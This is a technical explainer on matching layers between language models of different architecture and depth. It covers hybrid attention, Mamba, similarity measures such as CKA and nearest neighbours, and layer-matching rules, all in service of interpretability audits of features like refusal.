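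The residual stream needs no such shift, because it keeps what earlier full-attention layers wrote. *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) shows that once a full-attention layer has made every earlier token reachable, they all stay reachable in later layers. But when one layer in four uses full attention, a feature newly formed at a distant token may take up to four layers to arrive, and by the same reasoning up to six in B. If B's MLP in block 18 computes a feature marking the chemical as dangerous, a token 5,000 positions later can't read that feature directly until block 24. Comparing h_14 in A with h_21 in B could then wrongly list refusal as exclusive to A.

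### Linear attention mixed with full attention

A linear-attention layer also produces an attention output of the stream's width, but it reads from its recurrent state instead of from individual earlier tokens:

```
S_t = F_t S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ
a_t = W_O (S_tᵀ q_t)
```

S_t is the recurrent state, and F_t controls how much of the old state remains. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) studied Qwen3-Next on agent tasks and found very little overlap between the tokens its linear-attention layers drew on and those its full-attention layers drew on. This supports matching layers by attention type when the hook site is an attention output.

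The two kinds of layer can also share one task. Zeng and colleagues gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the full-attention layer in block 20 retrieves the answer, and the three linear layers just before it determine which key it looks for. Replacing the outputs of all three linear layers at the final token with those from a prompt about another key made the model give that key's value in 99% of cases. Replacing any one output alone never changed the answer. An auditor who compares single linear layers can therefore miss a computation that several perform together.

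Zeng and colleagues also transferred these outputs between independently trained models through learned linear maps. Granite 4.0 7B uses two full-attention layers for the lookup, each with its own group of state-space layers before it. Outputs from Qwen3.5-9B redirected Granite's answer in 4% of cases when inserted into the first group, and in 99% when inserted into both. One site in Qwen thus corresponds to two in Granite, and matching it to only one of them would have suggested that the models work differently.

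The computation itself also transferred. Granite's accuracy was 94% when Qwen's three layers replaced both of its groups, compared with 0% when the groups were missing and 18% when the researchers set the linear attention in Qwen's layers to zero. The reverse replacement worked poorly. For that test, Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen off after block 20 to prevent later layers from compensating. Accuracy was 46%, compared with 35% when Qwen's three layers were removed and 75% when they were left in place. These are strong causal results, but the task is very simple, and a feature such as refusal may not divide so neatly.

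Michalak and Abreu switched off all attention heads in two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba, which mix attention with recurrent or state-space layers, and the models could no longer find a fact hidden in a long text. This shows that attention is necessary for retrieval. It does not rule out a contribution from the other layers, although Michalak and Abreu concluded that only the attention layers perform retrieval. In the models Zeng and colleagues tested, removing the first linear or state-space layer cut accuracy to 5% or less even with all full-attention layers intact. When tracing a retrieval feature, the auditor should search a full-attention layer for the lookup and the layers before it for the choice of target.

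Moving a hook site by one block can also change the measured scale of the residual stream. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that the activations of certain tokens, most often the first, reach extreme values just before each full-attention layer, which then writes an opposite value that largely cancels the spike. In small models with one full-attention layer in six, the activation between spikes averaged 27–83% of the smaller of the two neighbouring spikes. With one in twelve, it averaged 5–47%.

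If B used linear attention between its full-attention layers, h_23 could contain a spike that has mostly disappeared by h_24. The auditor can exclude tokens with such spikes from dictionary training but must leave them unchanged in the model. In experiments by Su and colleagues, setting just the four largest entries of the first token to zero before each full-attention layer lowered average accuracy by 22–64%. Among published dictionaries, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude start and end tokens, while Qwen-Scope filters out activations above an unspecified size, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

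Some hybrids are easier to match because their developers converted them from a full-attention model. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes a conversion in which each layer either keeps full attention or switches to linear attention, and the layer numbers stay the same. Block 14 of the original is then the natural first match for block 14 of the hybrid, even if their attention types differ. However, further training may have moved some features.

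For hybrids trained from scratch, *Qwen-Scope* provides a test pair: Qwen3-8B, which uses full attention in every block, and Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid. Both models have residual streams with 4,096 dimensions, and both sets of dictionaries have about 64,000 features, with 50 or 100 active per token. However, Qwen3-8B has 36 blocks and Qwen3.5-9B has 32, and their training differs, so not every difference between them comes from attention.

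Kimi K3 combines several of these complications. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes it as having linear layers, gated latent attention and the grouped form of attention residuals. Each of its sublayers selects from at most nine vectors, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), so the auditor has to reconstruct a stream first.

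### Mamba: no separate attention or MLP

Mamba is a state-space model that uses no attention at all. Its blocks also have no separate MLP. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, describe a Mamba block in a simplified form:

```
c      = SiLU(convolution(W_in h))       combines the last few tokens
s      = state-space layer(c)            updates and reads the recurrent state
g      = SiLU(W_g h)                     gate, from the current token
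next h = h + W_o (s ⊙ g)
```

Because the block makes a single write in place of a transformer's separate attention and MLP writes, neither of those outputs has a counterpart on its own. The auditor can still compare the residual stream between blocks, and can compare the block's total write with the sum of a transformer's attention and MLP outputs, a + m.

Wang and colleagues used the residual stream to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 blocks, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both models have 768-dimensional streams, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the stream after every block of each model and recorded the features' activations on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then searched all of Mamba's blocks for the feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly, so they didn't have to decide which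 layers correspond.

The best of several hundred thousand correlations will be fairly high even by chance, so Wang and colleagues measured how much similarity to expect. Their lower baseline was a random dictionary with the same number of features and the same sparsity. They used a second Pythia trained from a different random seed and a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia as upper limits.

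| Pythia features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| random dictionary | below 0.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation therefore appears even between two models of the same design. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature about as well as they matched one in the second Pythia, with the two correlations within 0.05 of each other. Matching individual neurons instead of SAE features gave an average correlation of only 0.291. The ranking was the same for models with 2.8 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.792 for Mamba, 0.847 for another Pythia and 0.878 for the second set of SAEs. RWKV-169M, another recurrent design, had a lower similarity of 0.61.

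The gap of 0.044 between Mamba and the second Pythia may understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many blocks, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match. The highest correlations also came mostly from simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features often had the same theme in both models but responded most strongly to different examples, so the averages are weaker evidence for a complex concept like refusal. Because of this mismatch, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature unique to one architecture, and they warn that it may also cause false positives when crosscoders are used to find such features.

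The matches followed depth closely. A feature after block l of Pythia usually had its best match around block 2l of Mamba. In the reverse search, the average correlation was 0.74. Mamba's early blocks matched slightly earlier Pythia blocks than equal relative depth would predict, with its first seven mostly matching Pythia's first three. Wang and colleagues attribute both results to Mamba using a larger share of its blocks for simple features.

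They also found a timing difference in induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After reading "A B" and later "A" again, the model predicts B. In a transformer, one attention head records at B that A came before it, and a later head at the second A finds B and copies it. Mamba does something similar through the recurrent state of one layer, but the information about B enters that state at the token after B. Altering the state-space layer's input there lowered the score for B by 9 to 17 points, while altering it at B itself had almost no effect. An auditor who compares the same token in both models could therefore miss where Mamba stores this information.

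A later comparison of Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M shows why the baselines matter. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared one layer from each model and classed 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned. They measured how often two features fire on the same tokens, as a share of the tokens on which either fires. They set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after examining the scores, which ranged from 0.23 to 0.41 for the best matches. Without a random baseline, it's impossible to tell whether 0.35 is high. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would score 0.33.

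The layers they chose are also less closely matched than they seem. They hooked the outputs of block 12 of 24 in Mamba and block 3 of 6 in Pythia, and describe both sites as midpoints. If the blocks are numbered from zero, as is usual, the sites are 54% of the way through Mamba and 67% of the way through Pythia.

The recurrent state is the site furthest from anything in a standard transformer. It is a matrix, and in linear-attention layers such as Qwen3.5's, each token writes to it by adding the product of a key and a value. The features of a residual-stream SAE are vectors, so they can't represent these writes directly. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained dictionaries whose features are products of two vectors. In 92.4% of cases, replacing one of Qwen3.5-0.8B's writes with the best-fitting feature disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did. The figure for Mamba-2-370M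 was 88.1%, but in the one layer tested in Qwen3.5-4B the method did no better than chance. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds shared fewer than 1% of their individual features, so features of the recurrent state are not yet stable enough to match between models.

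## How can layers be matched by measuring their similarity?

When the architecture leaves several possible counterparts for a layer, a researcher can compare the activations themselves. They run the same texts through both models and record one vector per token, or per text, at every candidate site. This gives a matrix X for layer i of model A and a matrix Y for layer j of model B, each with n rows in the same order. A similarity measure reduces X and Y to one score, S_ij, and the scores for all pairs of layers form the similarity matrix. Comparing the residual stream after each of A's 32 blocks and B's 48 blocks gives a 32 × 48 matrix, or 1,536 scores. The researcher then uses a matching rule to choose which layers correspond.

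Each row has to refer to the same piece of text in both models. If the tokenizers differ, the researcher can average the activations over each word or each text, but the first token can distort these averages. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that averages over all tokens had a cosine similarity of almost 1 for nearly any two words, even random ones, because one very large activation at an early position dominated every average. Leaving out the first token solved the problem.

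### Four ways to score a pair of layers

**Linear CKA.** Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment as a way to compare networks. After subtracting each column's mean, it is:

```
CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)        ‖·‖ = root of the summed squared entries
```

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is equivalent to calculating the dot product of the activations for every pair of texts within each layer and then comparing the two tables of dot products. The layers can therefore have different widths. Directions with high variance dominate the score. A shared direction with a tenth of the variance of the highest-variance direction gets only a hundredth of the weight. The refusal direction that Reblitz-Richardson measured was in the lowest tenth of dimensions by variance, so two layers could have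 a CKA near 1 even if only one of them carried a refusal signal.

**Mutual k-nearest neighbours.** For each text t, the researcher finds the k texts with the closest activations in each layer, N_X(t) and N_Y(t), and counts how many they have in common:

```
mKNN(X, Y) = average over t of |N_X(t) ∩ N_Y(t)| / k
```

A single outlier hardly affects this score, because each text counts equally. The choice of texts affects it more. If the sample has ten texts on each of fifty subjects and k is 9, every layer that separates the subjects gets a perfect score, whatever else it represents.

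**Held-out R² of a stitching map.** The researcher fits a linear map W from X to Y on some of the texts and tests it on the rest:

```
W  minimises ‖Y_train − X_train W‖² + α‖W‖²
R² = 1 − ‖Y_test − X_test W‖² / ‖Y_test − mean‖²
```

The penalty α keeps the entries of W small, which makes this a ridge regression. The test texts are essential because a map from a layer with 4,096 dimensions can fit 4,000 training texts perfectly even if the two models have nothing in common. As with other stitching tests, the researcher should fit maps in both directions.

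Researchers sometimes train the map to preserve the second model's performance on a task rather than to reproduce its activations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that this can rank a layer as more similar to other layers than to itself, because the map produces activations unlike any the model normally has. Fitting the activations directly avoids this but, according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, penalises errors in directions that later layers do not use.

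**Correlation between SAE features.** Wang and colleagues used this measure to compare Pythia with Mamba. For a single pair of sites, with features p in A and q in B, it is:

```
score = average over p of  max over q of  corr(f_p, f_q)
```

This score depends on the dictionaries as well as the models. A wider dictionary for B offers more candidates and raises the best correlations, while a poorly trained one lowers them. Features that fire on only a few of the sampled tokens can also correlate by chance.

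| Measure | What leaves the score unchanged | Score for unrelated layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, or one scale factor for the whole layer | grows with width divided by number of texts |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours | any change that keeps the same nearest neighbours | k/(n − 1) |
| Held-out R² | nearly any invertible linear map of the input layer | about 0 or below |
| SAE feature correlation | any change of coordinates that the SAE can absorb, and the scale of each feature | depends on the dictionaries, so it needs a random dictionary as a baseline |

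*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the chance levels for CKA and nearest neighbours. For random activations with equal variance in all d directions, CKA is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of texts or tokens compared. With a width of 4,096, that is 0.80 for 1,000 texts and 0.04 for 100,000 tokens. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their baseline is lower. For nearest neighbours with k = 10, the chance level is 0.01 for 1,000 texts, whatever the width.

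### Tests with a known answer

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on networks with the same design but different random starting weights. A layer's best match should then be the layer with the same number in the other network. The table shows how often each measure found this match among ten small image networks and among ten transformer translation encoders with 12 sublayers each.

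| Measure | Image networks | Encoders, sublayer output | Encoders, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 99.1% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Canonical correlation (R²) | 10.6% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

The RBF kernel replaces dot products with a function that gives more weight to small distances. Canonical correlation finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, along which the activations correlate most strongly, regardless of how much they vary. Canonical correlation was almost useless on the image networks but among the best measures on the transformers, so how well a measure works on one architecture is a poor predictor of how well it works on another. Linear CKA, the most common choice, picked the wrong sublayer about a quarter of the time in the residual stream, even though the two networks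 had the same design. The RBF version did better only with a suitable kernel width. At half the width used in the table, its accuracy in the residual stream fell to 76.2%.

An auditor can run a simpler check on a single model. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, tests whether layers close together in a network score as more similar than layers further apart. On the language model SmolLM2 and one of the benchmark's datasets, a measure that allows only rotation met this condition in 97% of cases. SVCCA, a variant of canonical correlation that first discards low-variance directions, met it in 85%. A measure that cannot order the layers within A is unlikely to match them correctly with those of B.

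### When CKA is high almost everywhere

Yenugula (2026), in *Wiring Beats Blending*, used CKA to compare Pythia-1.4B with Pythia-410M, which both have 24 blocks and share a tokenizer and training data. Although these similarities should make layers easy to match, only three of the 24 layers (12.5%) had their best match at the same index. CKA averaged 0.883 for layers with the same index, but it was near 1 for almost every pair between about layer 4 and layer 22.

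The high scores are not explained by too small a sample. A version of CKA that corrects for sample size gave the same average, and an untrained 410M model scored only about 0.06 against the trained 1.4B model. However, the correction does not remove outliers, and Yenugula included all token positions. In the earlier example, one token in 1,000 had an activation vector a hundred times as long as the others. If both models have such an outlier on the same token, linear CKA is about 0.99 or higher even if the other 999 tokens are unrelated. The residual stream carries these outlier activations from block to block, so they could make a long run of layers look the same.

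Older work found a similar cause in image networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) examined bands of layers with very high CKA and found that a single direction, the first principal component, explained much of their variance. Removing it almost eliminated the band. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) reports that the same few inputs dominate that direction throughout the band. Each layer in the band still transformed its input nonlinearly, so layers with a CKA near 1 were not performing the same computation. Repeating the Pythia comparison without the first token, and then without the first principal component, would show whether the same explanation applies.

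Yenugula uses held-out R² instead. A ridge map fitted on 8,000 texts explained an average of 84.4% of the variance in the smaller model's activations on 2,000 other texts. A map restricted to a rotation and one scale factor explained 71.7%, so the two models differ mostly in their coordinates. This is good evidence that layers with the same index are linearly related. But Yenugula fitted no maps between layers with different indices, so the result doesn't show whether layer 12 of the larger model predicts layer 12 of the smaller one any better than layer 10 does.

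Outliers can also push CKA down. If only one model has the outlier, CKA falls close to 0 even if the models agree on every other token. This could easily happen when a model with gated attention, which has fewer large activations, is the counterpart of an ungated one. Cárdenas Piepereit found a striking disagreement between measures in the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of FLAN-T5-base:

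| Measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Training greatly reduced the two models' similarity as measured by CKA but increased it as measured by nearest neighbours. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few dimensions with very large activations in the trained models. The small sample may be just as important. The comparison used 24 pairs of concepts, and with 48 texts and a width of about 800, unrelated random activations would have a CKA of about 0.94, so the untrained score of 0.81 may be mostly chance.

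CKA also produced poor layer maps in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. The researchers predicted one model's activations from another's and checked how often the nearest real activation belonged to the right prompt. For models of similar size, the match was correct 83% of the time with a learned layer map, 73% with relative depth and 54% with a map based on CKA. However, the CKA map weights all source layers by their scores, so it may mix most of the layers together if the scores are nearly equal. The low result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that CKA ranks the layers wrongly.

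### Layer patterns in SAE features

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared residual-stream SAEs layer by layer. It paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. It then used two measures to test whether the paired features' directions were arranged similarly in both models. SVCCA measures how strongly linear combinations of the main directions can be made to correlate, while representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether features far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

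Similarity was highest between middle layers. Layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70m were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer Pythia-160m, and the last layer of the smaller model was most similar to late layers of the larger one. Two pairs of Gemma models were also most similar in their middle layers. Early layers were much less similar, and layer 0 had no significant similarity to any layer of the other model.

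SVCCA and RSA differed widely in how strong a match they indicated. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA only 0.195, although both were far above the scores for randomly paired features (0.009 and 0.0004). The average correlation between paired features was not a reliable substitute for either measure, because some layer pairs had a moderately high average correlation, such as 0.6, but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

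Lan and colleagues kept only about 10–30% of the feature pairs. They removed features for punctuation and padding, pairs without a shared keyword among their top tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. The similarity they found therefore applies to a minority of features that already agree. This is less of a problem for choosing layers, because an auditor can use shared features to line up the models and then look for missing features at the matched layers. But nearly every layer pair after layer 0 beat random pairing at the 1% level, so statistical significance can't identify the best pair.

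### From the matrix to a matching

Suppose that a small version of A has four layers and a small version of B has six, with these similarity scores:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| A4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

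The simplest rule is to match each layer of B with its highest-scoring layer in A. This matches B3 with A3 and B4 with A2, so the layers cross, although the score differences responsible are only 0.01 and 0.02. The result also depends on which model the auditor starts from, since B2's best match is A2 but A2's best match is B4.

A weighted average is less sensitive to such small differences. Cheng and colleagues applied one to a CKA matrix, with k = 5, to estimate which depth of a baseline each layer of their Engram model corresponds to:

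```
a_j = Σ S_ij · i / Σ S_ij        over the k layers i with the highest S_ij
```

With k = 3 in the example, B3 and B4 no longer cross:

```
B3:  (0.60·1 + 0.90·2 + 0.91·3) / 2.41 = 2.13
B4:  (0.92·2 + 0.90·3 + 0.70·4) / 2.52 = 2.91
```

With k = 2, they would still cross, at 2.503 and 2.495. Averaging also shifts the matches for the first and last layers towards the middle of the model. B1 clearly matches A1 best, but its average is 1.81 because A has no earlier layer to balance A2 and A3.

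Another approach is to require the layers to stay in order. Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, do this with dynamic programming, which builds the best path through the matrix one cell at a time:

```
dp[i,j] = S_ij + max( dp[i−1,j−1],
                      dp[i−1,j] − γ·δ,
                      dp[i,j−1] − γ·δ )        δ = |i/L_A − j/L_B|
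```

A diagonal step in the path matches layer i with layer j, while a step down or across skips a layer. The penalty for skipping grows as the path moves further from equal relative depth, and γ sets its size. The path must start with the two inputs and end with the two last layers. Bhattacharya and colleagues then keep only the diagonal steps as matches.

The formula needs a change before it can work on deep transformers. It adds S_ij at every step, so a step across and a step down collect two scores, while a diagonal step to the same cell collects only one. Unless γ is large, the best path avoids diagonal steps and matches almost nothing. This matters less in the graph networks they merged, which have only two or three layers each. A simple fix is to count the score only for matches:

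```
dp[i,j] = max( dp[i−1,j−1] + S_ij,  dp[i−1,j] − γ·δ,  dp[i,j−1] − γ·δ )
```

With γ = 0.3, the best path in the example matches A1 with B1, A2 with B3, A3 with B4 and A4 with B6. These scores add up to 3.60, and skipping B2 and B5 subtracts 0.05, for a total of 3.55. The next-best path, which matches A2 with B2 instead of B3, totals 3.525. This rule cannot detect when two models do the same things in a different order. The penalty also favours equal relative depth, so the result is not independent evidence that matching by relative depth works.

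Optimal transport lets a layer have several partners. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, give all layers of a model equal shares of a total weight of 1 and look for the cheapest way to distribute them over the other model's layers:

```
minimise Σ P_ij C_ij     with  Σ_j P_ij = 1/L_A,  Σ_i P_ij = 1/L_B,  P_ij ≥ 0
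```

C_ij is the cost of matching layers i and j, and P_ij is the weight that the plan assigns to the pair. Every layer has to take part, so one generic layer can't become everyone's best partner. If both models have the same number of layers, the best plan pairs them one to one. Otherwise, some layers have to split their weight. With a cost of 1 − S_ij, the example gives:

| Layer of B | Best partner | Weighted average, k = 3 | Order-preserving | Optimal transport |
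|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | A1 | 1.81 | A1 | A1 |
| B2 | A2 | 1.96 | none | half A1, half A2 |
| B3 | A3 | 2.13 | A2 | A3 |
| B4 | A2 | 2.91 | A3 | A2 |
| B5 | A3 | 3.04 | none | half A3, half A4 |
| B6 | A4 | 3.20 | A4 | A4 |

B3 and B4 still cross under optimal transport, because it ignores the order of the layers. However, Shah and Khosla found plans close to the diagonal when they compared Llama and Qwen models, whereas best-partner matching gave noisier results. Their reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for the layer matches. For Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, the correlation between real and reconstructed activations was 0.558 with the best plan and 0.510 after they shuffled which layers it matched. In the other five pairs, shuffling lowered the correlation by only 0.009 to 0.022. The shuffled plans beat best-partner matching in four of the six pairs, so combining several layers, whichever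 they are, may account for much of the benefit.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* studies learned maps that predict one model's activations from another's. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, the maps roughly preserved the order of the layers, but each target layer drew on a band of source layers, and allowing only one source layer made predictions worse. The maps also worked better when they could change with the prompt. This suggests that a layer may have no single fixed counterpart. However, better prediction alone doesn't prove it, because several layers nearly always give a regression more information than one.

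### How searching for the best match inflates scores

Choosing the highest of many scores favours pairs that scored well by luck. Gröger and colleagues show that for M pairs of unrelated layers, whose scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum can be as high as:

```
μ + C σ √(log M)        C = a constant
```

Deeper models can appear more alike simply because they have more pairs of layers to search. In simulations with random data, the highest CKA was clearly greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Neighbouring layers in real models resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons but doesn't remove the problem. Correcting each pair's score separately didn't remove it either.

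Gröger and colleagues instead correct the number that the researcher will report:

1. Calculate the whole similarity matrix and the reported statistic T, such as its maximum.
2. Shuffle the texts in model B, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and calculate T again. Repeat this many times (they used 200 shuffles in their simulations).
3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of these values exceed, and report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

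If the highest CKA is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.40, the corrected score is 0.50. An auditor who reports the total of an order-preserving path has to find a new best path for each shuffled matrix. Shuffling whole documents is safer than shuffling single tokens, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

The correction changed the results of an earlier comparison of 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. The correction reduced this correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. This favours mutual nearest neighbours for comparing models of different width, although the study did not test whether this measure identifies the right layer.

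When two language models process the same text, the similarity between their layers will almost always exceed a shuffled baseline, so exceeding it does not prove that h_24 matches h_16 better than h_22 does. To test that, the auditor can draw new samples from the same documents, with replacement, and repeat the matching on each sample. If the best match for h_16 varies from h_20 to h_27, the data support a range of layers rather than a single one.

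### Choosing layers for the audit

The auditor should divide the texts into three sets: one to fit any maps or dictionaries, one to choose the layers and one to test the final claim. Suppose the auditor tries A's refusal direction at all 48 layers of B, picks the layer where it works best and reports the result on the same prompts. The success rate will be too high, for the same reason that the maximum of a similarity matrix is. Searching all layers is fine if the auditor fixes the choice before using the test prompts.

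The texts for choosing layers should include harmful requests as well as ordinary text. A sample without them has little variation along the refusal direction, so no measure can find the layers where that direction matches. It also makes sense to combine measures with different weaknesses, such as mutual nearest neighbours and held-out R² in both directions, and to leave out the first token. If the measures give different layers, the auditor should keep all of them as candidates.

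The audit report should include the whole similarity matrix, next to the average matrix from the shuffled texts. The best score alone doesn't show whether it comes from a narrow peak or from a band like the one in Pythia, where almost any layer would have scored just as well.

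## Does equal relative depth find the matching layer?

The simplest rule for matching layers needs no activations. It picks the layer that lies the same fraction of the way through the other model:

```
l_B = round(L_B · l_A / L_A)
```

A has 32 blocks and B has 48, so the rule multiplies A's layer numbers by 1.5 and matches h_16 with h_24. Odd-numbered layers of A fall halfway between two layers of B. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 16.5 (for h_11) rounds down to 16, but 19.5 (for h_13) rounds up to 20. Half a block rarely matters, but researchers who round differently will report different pairs.

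McDougall and colleagues use relative depth to place the multi-layer crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2. Each of these crosscoders covers four layers of one Gemma 3 model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth:

| Model | Blocks | 25% | 50% | 65% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 1B | 26 | 7 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| 4B | 34 | 9 | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| 12B | 48 | 12 | 24 | 31 | 41 |
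| 27B | 62 | 16 | 31 | 40 | 53 |

These layer numbers count from zero, so the residual stream after layer 5 of the 270M model is h_6, a third of the way through. The stream after layer 16 of the 27B model is h_17, only 27% of the way through. The percentages are a convenient way to spread four sites over a model, but they aren't evidence that the sites correspond across model sizes.

Jiralerspong and Bricken chose layers at roughly equal relative depth. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 blocks and the Qwen model has 36, so layer 12 of the first would match layer 18 of the second, but they used layer 16.

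### Evidence for a diagonal

If the rule works, the highest scores in a similarity matrix should run diagonally from the first layers of both models to the last. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, looked for this pattern in 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the residual stream after every block at the last token of each text. They scored every pair of layers by mutual k-nearest neighbours, with k = 10. In all 276 pairs of models, layers near the diagonal were more similar on average than layers away from it.

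Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the scores in a matrix are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would exaggerate the evidence. Wolfram and Schein therefore cut each matrix into 5 × 5 blocks and reassembled it from randomly chosen blocks 100,000 times. This keeps the local similarity but breaks up any diagonal. The p-value is the share of reassembled matrices whose gap between diagonal and off-diagonal scores is at least as large as the real matrix's. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484 with 5 × 5 blocks and 0.0154 with 10 × 10 blocks.

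The 276 pairs are not independent tests, because nine of the models are Llamas, six are Gemmas, and several are fine-tuned versions of others in the set. However, the diagonal also appeared in every pairing with Mixtral 8x7B, which is a mixture-of-experts model, and with Falcon Mamba 7B, which has no attention.

Csordás and colleagues tested the rule with linear maps. They trained one map from each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to each layer of Qwen2.5-14B. With 28 and 48 blocks, that makes 1,344 maps. For each map f they measured the relative error:

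```
error = ‖h_14B − f(h_1.5B)‖ / ‖h_14B‖
```

Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but the lowest errors formed a clear diagonal. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more blocks. The linear maps support this conclusion less strongly than they support the layer match, because they show only that the smaller model's layer contains the information, not how either model computed it. The error is also divided by the activation vector's full length, so a large component that is the same for every text can make a map look accurate. The two models also belong to the same family and share a tokenizer, which should make matching easier.

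Both studies measured the residual stream. Neither shows that attention or MLP outputs at equal relative depth correspond.

### How precise the diagonal is

Wolfram and Schein's test uses a generous definition of the diagonal. For a model with n layers and a shallower one with m, layer i of the first and layer j of the second count as on the diagonal if:

```
j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m
```

When both models have the same number of layers, this is the ordinary diagonal. Otherwise it is a band that widens with the difference in depth:

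| Models | Layers | Width of the band | Share of all layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B | 28 and 32 | 5 layers | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B | 32 and 42 | 11 layers | 26% |
| A and B | 32 and 48 | 17 layers | 35% |
| Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B | 32 and 80 | 49 layers | 61% |

One edge of the band matches layers with the same number of blocks before them, and the other matches layers with the same number of blocks after them. Equal relative depth runs from the first edge to the second. All three rules therefore lie inside the band, so the test can't show which is best.

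Wolfram and Schein also plotted, for each pair of models, every layer's most similar layer in the other model, which tests the rule more directly. The best matches were always close to proportional depth, although they don't quantify how close.

The paper's opening example shows that layers can match well without being at equal relative depth. For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Equal relative depth would match Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13, seven layers earlier, a difference of about 16% of Gemma's depth. For the same text, Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six neighbours, and equal relative depth would pick Gemma's layer 39. Both pairs lie exactly on the edge of the band, with 22 blocks remaining in each model after the first pair and two after the second.

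Layer 13 may agree with layer 10 even more closely than layer 20 does, and Wolfram and Schein did not present layer 20 as the best match. Many of the shared neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. A surface feature like this could remain prominent over many layers, so high agreement on one text is weak evidence that a particular layer is the best match.

### Early layers match by number, middle layers are compressed

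Matching layers depart most from equal relative depth when the models differ greatly in depth. In the matrix for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, but many of Llama's middle layers corresponded to a few layers of Mistral. The late layers were fairly similar to one another, so the diagonal was weaker there.

Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of every size have to parse their input, so the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one to one. Smaller models might then fit the more abstract work of the middle layers into fewer blocks. But a one-to-one match for the first 15 layers is hard to reconcile with best matches that stay near proportional depth. Layer 12 of Mistral would correspond to layer 12 of the 80-layer Llama under one-to-one matching, but to layer 30 under proportional depth.

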